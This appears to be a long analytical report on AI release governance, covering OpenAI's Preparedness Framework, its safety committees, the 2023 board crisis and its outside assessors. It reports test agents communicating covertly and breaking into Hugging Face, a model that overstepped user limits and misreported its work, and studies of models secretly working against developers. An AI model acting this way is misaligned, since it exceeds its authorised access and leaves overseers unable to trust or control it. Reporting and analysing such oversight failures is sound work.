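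Cooperatives also have little to offer an outside investor. READ-COOP pays no interest on its shares, and members who leave can't sell them for more if the business has grown. Under the statutes, an investing member needs more than 1,000 shares, costing over €250,000, to get the five votes that an archive gets for €5,000. These rules protect members from a takeover, but anyone who wants a financial return, or control in proportion to their money, will invest elsewhere.

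Terras and colleagues, who support cooperative AI, suggest that governments pay for the initial research and that users then take over the service, as happened with Transkribus. This worked for a tool that had a clear purpose and an existing community of archivists and historians, and that could improve gradually and charge for each page. It would be harder with a general model, which needs a large new investment every time its developers want to keep up with competitors.

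Argast suggests that governments could fund member-owned AI infrastructure much as the United States supported rural electricity cooperatives. Private companies saw little profit in connecting rural areas, so a 1936 law helped residents build their own networks. In 2023, 831 electric distribution cooperatives served 42 million people. The example shows that cooperatives can own expensive equipment if the state helps them pay for it. But a leading AI model is out of date within a year or two, while a power line can last for decades, so a single round of public loans would benefit an AI cooperative for less time.

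A public funder would probably want conditions as well. It might require a cooperative to publish the model so that all taxpayers could use it, or to keep it closed for security reasons. In either case, the funder would have made part of the release decision before the members first met.

The cheapest option for a cooperative is to download a published model rather than train its own, then adapt it and run it on its own computers. This is close to what Hypha and CanTrust have in mind. Members could then decide which tasks to use the model for and what data to give it. However, the model's developer would already have decided what it learned and whether to publish it, and the developer's managers would not answer to the cooperative's members.

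## Paid staff: safety review and what reaches the board

Most cooperative members and most company directors cannot test a model themselves, so they rely on what paid staff tell them. OpenAI has written down how its staff should test a model and who should read the results, which lets outsiders compare the procedure with what the company did in 2026.

Before a release, staff send their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees. It advises the chief executive, who decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the process and can halt a release, but it must first learn of a reason to do so.

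### From test results to a recommendation

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers models that might cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so a later version may change the steps described here.

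Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

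The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to some that only its employees will use. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes the terms of an existing release, for instance by publishing the weights of a model it had only hosted. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined user may find a way round refusals. If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, staff should also consider fine-tuning the model first, as an attacker could. They collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. It also considers how reliable the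 tests were, so a high score does not automatically mean that the model has crossed a threshold.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards worked in tests, and the risk that remains. The advisory group can then ask for more tests or recommend release, a narrower release, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours adding conditions over recommending that the company withhold the model.

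The group may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more cautious than the rival. This resembles the argument that someone else will publish a similar model anyway, but it sets conditions on acting on that argument.

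### The chief executive decides

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or someone they appoint for the purpose, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group has no veto, and management can decide without its participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

That rule lets a chief executive who learns of a sudden danger stop a model without waiting for a committee to meet. More worryingly, it also lets the chief executive release a model before the committee has finished its review.

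Management also appoints the advisory group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms, and management can reappoint them or let them go, so someone who often recommends against release has some reason to worry about being replaced. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation may reflect one person's judgement even if several people took part. Fama and Jensen expected surviving organisations to separate those who manage a decision from those who control it, but at OpenAI that separation only really begins with the board.

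OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, except where the information is highly sensitive. An employee could therefore find out that the chief executive had overruled the group, and report it internally if it seemed to break the rules.

OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't require staff to send each recommendation to the SSC before a release. The committee learns about a model if managers tell it or if it asks.

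Questioning staff takes time and knowledge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments to the state attorneys general, notes that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists entirely of part-time board members. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff of its own to help them oversee the company. If that is right, the committee depends heavily on the employees it is supposed to supervise. Aghion and Tirole expect real authority to pass to the subordinate in this situation.

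### Which reviews are compulsory

The Preparedness Framework combines firm duties with several optional steps.

| Step | When it happens | Can OpenAI skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Before every release the framework covers | No |
| Capabilities Report to the advisory group | After those tests | No |
| Deep dive | When the advisory group wants more evidence | Yes |
| Advisory group's assessment of safeguards | When a model reaches High or Critical | Not in the normal procedure, but the chief executive can decide without the group |
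| Tests by outsiders | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available | Yes |
| Chief executive's decision | Before every covered release | No |
| SSC review | When the SSC chooses | Yes |

The firm duties are therefore to test the model and report the results. Nobody outside management has to agree before a release.

These duties depend on the people who carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

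More recent wording casts doubt on the advisory group's role. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. But it says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC.

The word "may" could reflect the many small decisions that staff make at each stage, most of which never needed the advisory group's attention. It could also mean that OpenAI now treats the group's review as optional even for dangerous models. The first reading fits better with the Preparedness Framework, under which the group must at least receive the test results for every covered release. On either reading, a project's own safety staff might carry out the compulsory safety review without involving the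 group.

The difference matters most for dangers that nobody suspects. Suppose staff wrongly clear ten dangerous models but have doubts about four, and send only those to the advisory group. Even if the group catches all four, the other six go ahead.

### The version for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI risks penalties in California if it breaks the newer framework, while the older one is mainly a voluntary commitment.

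The critics are right that the advisory group's role looks smaller. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group approves the descriptions of how a model might cause harm, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and assesses its safeguards. Under the newer document, staff write a justification for accepting a model's risks, "as informed by recommendations from" the group and outside experts, "as available and appropriate". A model that passes "may be approved", but OpenAI does not specify in that document who approves it.

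However, the newer document refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail, so the basic arrangement still applies, and the group advises while the chief executive decides. It is less clear whether a regulator could enforce rules that the newer document includes only by cross-reference.

Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI promises only that it "may" consult outside experts. This change is smaller than it seems, because the earlier Preparedness Framework already let OpenAI decide whether a release needed outside testing. Two other gaps are more serious. The newer framework does not repeat the commitment to halt development of a Critical model until adequate safeguards exist, and it mostly covers released models, with only limited coverage of internal use.

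In other respects, the newer framework is stricter. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, whereas the older threshold was thousands of casualties. It also covers manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

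The SSC's role in changing these rules is clearer than its role in applying them. Staff must present any important change to the newer framework to the committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, but neither document requires them to present each model.

### The first Critical model

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

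The Preparedness Framework gave little guidance on safeguards for a model with Astra's rating. It requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI had expected to add those standards before any model reached that rating, but it had not done so when it announced Astra's, as Not For Private Gain points out. The campaign accuses OpenAI of improvising Astra's safeguards.

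OpenAI did slow down in August, when it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI also described safeguards for Astra when it announced the rating, so it could argue that it had met the purpose of the rule, if not its wording. But an advisory group without an agreed standard must judge the safeguards case by case, which gives the chief executive more room to disagree with the group.

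OpenAI has not withheld every model it rated Critical. On 5 November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model finds security flaws so that researchers can fix them. Limited access is a defensible compromise as long as OpenAI does not release the weights.

### Decisions before the Hugging Face attack

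In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Not For Private Gain used later disclosures by OpenAI and its employees to assemble this record of what staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| From May | Agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages | Did not recognise the significance |
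| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a particular evaluation | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired the server |
| 7 July | No new warning recorded | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| About a week after the attack | OpenAI's own models were responsible | Disclosed this on 21 July |

OpenAI identified its models only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police. One of its main monitoring systems, which scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, was not running on these evaluations.

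The record does not name the person who chose to continue. Incident responders gave the 27 June advice, and the record attributes the July decisions only to the company. It is also not public when any senior manager first heard about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC before the attack. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation that followed.

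None of these were release decisions, which helps explain why OpenAI's release procedure did not catch the problem. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers models that are about to go into use, and it covers a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that it could be severely dangerous at that stage. Staff therefore had to decide whether to stop or continue a test when the problem may have looked to them like a technical fault. The SSC's power to halt a release did not help, because this was an evaluation and the SSC might not have known about it.

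Not For Private Gain describes the attack as foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, when we know which few warnings mattered among everything staff saw that summer. An OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Those incidents make the decision to continue look worse, but they may also explain it, since people who often see minor incidents can stop treating them as warnings.

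The *Frontier Governance Framework* had been in force for only weeks. In its incident response outline, OpenAI tells staff to judge how severe an event is and notify "appropriate internal teams". The outline includes reporting to outside authorities where the law requires it, but no step for informing the SSC.

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. According to Help Net Security, its monitoring system now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June it would have continued unless staff had a reason to stop it.

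The rule covers training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools, and all use of Astra with tools. A pause doesn't require approval from the chief executive or a committee. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to an activity's computing cost, and too many false alarms could lead staff to dismiss real ones.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set, or for telling them accurately what work it had done (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

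Jain said developers want a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle, but a persistent model may also do things that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models, but apparently didn't stop as reliably as OpenAI wanted when it should have.

These grounds differ from the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Jain did not say that the model had crossed a new threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The framework does treat following instructions as a possible safeguard, so the advisory group could have considered the problem, but CBS News does not mention a recommendation from the group or any involvement by the board. The SSC had formally delayed other models, so it may have been involved here too. The public record shows only that the company decided and a senior member of staff announced it.

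The case is still useful evidence because OpenAI held back a model that was better in a way customers would value, for reasons its own staff found in testing. In November it cited the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* as an example of taking more time to meet its standards. But outsiders cannot tell whether the safety staff persuaded the chief executive or he would have made the same choice without them.

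### Safety cases

By November 2026 OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear power stations. A safety case requires the team to show why a model should go ahead, rather than letting it go ahead because staff tested it against a threshold and found no sign of danger.

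OpenAI has been cautious in describing its progress on safety cases. In late September it called them "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines OpenAI published at the time covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, and not internal use or release. In its November post, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes, which is weaker than requiring one before any model can move forward.

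A good safety case could help the SSC. A part-time director can't check hundreds of test results, but can ask which step in an argument is weakest and what would happen if it were wrong. But if the people who want to release a model also write the argument for it, a confident document may be more misleading than a table of scores, unless someone independent has examined the evidence.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

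In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their work also supports OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary AI safety agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

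Each assessor has a different task. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check models after training. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

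Apollo's publication terms, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, are the most detailed. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

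Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit is significant because the Hugging Face incident involved models under test, and because some of the most capable models spend months inside the company before release.

These terms still improve on some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Unlike a general power of approval, Apollo's right to disclose that something is missing lets readers judge how much they have not seen.

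Assessors have less access than Altman's promise suggested. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. This would make it harder to find people like the responders who dealt with the June warning, unless OpenAI had already put them on the list.

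OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Security is a fair reason for some limits, since an outsider with an employee's access to unreleased models could leak them. But security doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose whom the assessors interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes this criticism strongly, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

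The previous inquiry shows why time and access matter. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. thezvi reports that three OpenAI safety researchers who worked closely on that inquiry have since lost their jobs, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. All three have criticised the new terms. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking freely.

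According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, and this is the largest gap for decisions about release. They may find a dangerous model or a weak test, but they will not establish whether the chief executive overruled the advisory group or whether the SSC heard about an incident in time. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to look at how test results affect release decisions.

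### Ai2 and fully open models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo language models. Outside researchers can test a published OLMo model without an agreement with Ai2 and report the results without anyone's approval. For a model that is already public, this is better access than any of OpenAI's assessors have.

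It comes too late to affect the release, so any internal review has to find the serious problems before then. The same would be true of OpenAI's procedure whenever the company published weights.

The data and code can show outsiders how Ai2 built OLMo, but not who inside the institute could have refused to publish it or what evidence that person saw. That information would have to come from the institute's internal rules and records, and it matters more as the models become more capable.

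## Boards: approving, delaying and dismissing

OpenAI's safety staff advise the chief executive, and only its directors can overrule him. Directors can require their own approval before a release, delay it, or replace the executives who want it. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days. Delay has worked better. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has held up several models since then, apparently without resistance from managers.

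### What each power needs

When a board must approve every release, nothing goes out until the directors agree, even if no one suspects a problem. For this to work, managers must submit every model, and directors need the time and knowledge to judge it. The organisation also has to define what counts as a release. OpenAI's troublesome update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed a product people were already using, and managers could easily have considered such a change too routine for the board.

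Delaying releases takes less of the directors' time than approving each one, since they act only when something worries them. But they have to hear about a model before its launch, and staff must use the extra time to learn something. Suppose a four-week delay loses 4 units of benefit and gives testers a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise do 300 units of harm. The expected gain is 6 units, more than the 4 lost, so the delay is worthwhile. If the testers are busy with another model and the chance falls to 1%, the expected gain is 3, and the board should let the release go ahead. Delay is usually worth more before an organisation publishes a model's weights than before it offers hosted access.

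To dismiss an executive, a board needs a majority of its directors, a successor, and staff who will work for that successor. An executive who thinks the board could never manage this has little reason to be careful about what to propose.

| Power | What directors need to know | Who must cooperate | If directors do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Enough to judge each model | Managers, who submit every model | The model stays unreleased |
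| Delay | That a release is coming, and a reason for concern | Managers, who hold the model back, and testers | The release goes ahead |
| Dismissal | How the executives have behaved over time | A successor, staff and funders | The executives stay |

### Why the board dismissed Altman

In November 2023, six people sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI: Sam Altman, his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. Brockman did not attend the meeting. The directors removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as OpenAI's president. He resigned the same day.

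The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The board did not mention an unsafe model or a disputed release. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who blamed a difference in culture, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercial growth and Sutskever and his allies favouring the nonprofit's mission. Both explanations could be true if the directors believed that commercial pressure had led Altman to keep things from them, but they did not say so in the announcement.

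A complaint about a chief executive's candour is still relevant to releases, because directors who cannot trust what he tells them have no sound basis for approving a model or asking for a delay. They may then see replacing him as the only way to make their other powers useful again.

### What the directors knew about releases

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). According to the extracts in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, she also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She accused him of concealing his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund while claiming to have no financial interest in the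 company. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* also reports her claim that he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

The ChatGPT story attracted the most attention, but it is not the most serious of these claims. OpenAI based ChatGPT on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series, and customers could already use similar models, so managers may sincerely have thought the launch too minor to report to the board. But more than 100 million people signed up within two months, which suggests that a rule about notifying directors should also depend on how many people a product might reach.

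False information about safety processes could have affected every release, because directors who wrongly believe that staff have carried out a review have no reason to ask for a delay. Toner said she could not share all her examples, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or how much they mattered.

Several of these people testified in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a case in which Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. Toner repeated that she had discovered ChatGPT through screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026) reported that she had not been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, from Courthouse News, reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had lacked confidence in the information they received.

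A lawyer asked Altman whether he agreed with Toner's and McCauley's testimony that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. The reported denial was general and did not address ChatGPT or the safety processes.

Toner and McCauley had both voted to dismiss Altman, so they had an interest in justifying the decision, and he had an interest in denying their claims. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, may be a more useful witness because she had signed a letter in 2023 demanding Altman's return. Lopatto nevertheless describes her testimony about his honesty as similar to Toner's.

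KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal. But the jury decided Musk's claims about the charity, so its verdict does not settle what Altman told the directors about safety.

Another witness, the former safety employee Rosie Campbell, spoke about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group at OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model in question was not very risky, but that the company needed reliable processes before its technology became more powerful. Such processes also help directors, who cannot assume that every model reaching them has been reviewed if staff sometimes skip reviews for harmless models.

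### Why the dismissal did not last

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's next board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety.

Murati was the only manager who knew about the dismissal in advance, according to Brockman. The directors appointed her interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. By then sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees.

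On 20 November Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board later.

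Staff, investors and Microsoft forced this reversal without needing a vote. The staff knew how to build and run the models, and the board could not replace 670 of them in a week. Investors could press the directors because the company needed money, and Microsoft could offer the staff jobs.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave much more believable. Staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, so they could leave together at much less personal risk. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had made the offer to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would also have threatened Microsoft's investment.

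The offer also weakened the best argument for holding firm. A nonprofit board does not have to preserve its company in all circumstances, and might accept its ruin if this made AI safer. But if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same work outside the nonprofit's control.

A simple calculation shows how sure the board would have had to be that staff would stay. Suppose that holding firm gains G for the mission if they stay and loses H if they leave. With s as the probability that they stay, holding firm is worthwhile only when sG is greater than (1 − s)H, which means

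s > H / (G + H).

If losing the staff would be four times as bad as success would be good, the board has to be at least 80% confident that they will stay. Microsoft's offer made the staff less likely to stay. It probably also made their departure worse for the mission, because they would still be working together on the same kind of models.

Signing a letter is easier than resigning, so some of the 670 would probably have stayed if the directors had refused its demands. The directors might also have kept more support by briefing senior staff, agreeing on a lasting successor and explaining their evidence. Explaining the evidence would not have persuaded everyone, though, because the signatories objected to more than the board's poor preparation. They also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast without considering safety.

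Toner said in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful. In Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she argues that people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that involve more people with a wider range of views.

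### From an advisory committee to a power to halt releases

OpenAI created the SSC on 28 May 2024, about six months after Altman's return. Four directors led it: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five members were senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the original nine, counting Altman, worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes.

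The employees could explain technical work that part-time directors would have struggled to follow alone. Altman's membership was harder to defend, because he could help write the committee's advice on decisions that he or his subordinates had made, and then take part when the board considered that advice.

Altman left the committee later in 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By late 2025 the SSC had four members, all directors. They included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, according to SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

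In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan and negotiated conditions. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them, including these:

- the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it;
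- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests;
- the SSC's chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings;
- within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because a model can be unsafe in ways that OpenAI's tests do not measure. For example, it might give no help with weapons or cyberattacks but still encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves. Kolter said in 2025 that the committee considers AI's effects on mental health as well as catastrophic dangers.

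On safety questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, so they cannot weigh the danger of a model against the revenue from releasing it, as directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could. They might still bring in commercial consequences by describing them as consequences for the mission, for example by arguing that the revenue would pay for safety research or that a delay would help a less careful rival.

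The scope of the duty and of the committee's powers is also unclear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". If managers can classify the timing of a launch as a product decision, the company's directors may consider shareholders' interests after all.

OpenAI also has not published the contract that gives the SSC its rights over the company. Not For Private Gain describes these as an approval right, which could mean that a release needs the committee's consent. Delaware's summary describes a power to require safeguards or halt releases, which could mean that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, says that the SSC has the final say on new models such as Astra. That would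 be true under either arrangement, as long as the committee knows about the model in time.

The conditions only partly solve that problem. Kolter receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety. If managers don't tell the company's board about a danger, he won't learn of it through this rule. The Foundation also has a right of access to the company's employees, so the committee can question staff directly, but it has to know whom to ask. This is an improvement on 2023, but it would not by itself prevent the kind of misinformation that Toner described.

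### Two formal requests for delay

In a late 2025 interview, Kolter said that the SSC could ask for a delay until the company had met certain conditions. He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Not For Private Gain quotes his sworn testimony from May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that its questions or requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model "many other times". He said that nobody had pushed back.

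Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a nonprofit's directors have slowed the release of a leading AI company's models. He was testifying in a case against OpenAI, so he had some reason to present its oversight favourably, but he was under oath and other people knew the facts.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what concerns, and it is unclear whether staff changed the models during the delays. Kolter's description could cover a month's wait while engineers repaired a serious flaw, which would be strong evidence of effective oversight, or two days to finish paperwork, which would be much weaker evidence.

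The lack of resistance is similarly hard to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or they may have found its requests easy to meet. Executives might also hold back a model when they expect the committee to object, in which case the committee would influence the outcome without making a request. Outsiders don't know how many models the committee considered, so they cannot tell whether two formal delays in about two years is many or few.

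Directors who delay a model by asking questions, rather than making a formal request, do not have to declare it unsafe before they understand it, and managers who want to launch have an incentive to answer quickly. This can work like prior approval, because the model is not released until the committee is satisfied. But questions only help if directors know roughly what to ask. They could not have asked why test agents were exchanging messages before the Hugging Face attack if nobody had told them about the messages.

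Questions also leave the public little to examine. Directors can later point to a formal request that failed, but an unanswered question may leave no sign that the committee was worried. The SSC could publish the number of delays and the general reason for each without revealing technical secrets or naming unreleased models.

Kolter's testimony covers only the period before the most eventful months. By September, he had not commented publicly on the 2026 safety incidents, according to Сизов. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach.

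### How independent the directors are

The SSC answers to the Foundation's board. Nine of that board's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano.

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. He led alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role, he will take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations, which reduces the conflict of interest but deprives the government of his help with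 that work.

Christiano is not an obvious ally of management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of such a catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He described joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

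His appointment should make the board better informed as well as more independent. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the board understood one in five proposals and the staff's preference prevailed 72% of the time. If expert directors helped the board understand half of all proposals, that figure would fall to 45%. The other directors would still have to follow an argument they might not be able to check.

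OpenAI had originally planned for an existing director to leave the company's board. Instead, it appointed Christiano to the Foundation's board only, which did not reduce the number of people on both boards. That number had grown in July 2026, when OpenAI put two others on both. Nine of eleven Foundation directors (82%) now sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight (88%) in October 2025.

The full Foundation board is unlikely to stop a release that the company's board supported, because nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards. A majority is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the shared directors to join them. Those four would have to oppose a decision that they had made, or allowed managers to make, as members of the company's board.

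Christiano and Kolter are closer to a majority on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) than on the full board. If the committee's four members from late 2025 all remain, Christiano is the fifth, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. OpenAI has not published the committee's voting rules, so it is unclear whether a majority is enough to halt a release.

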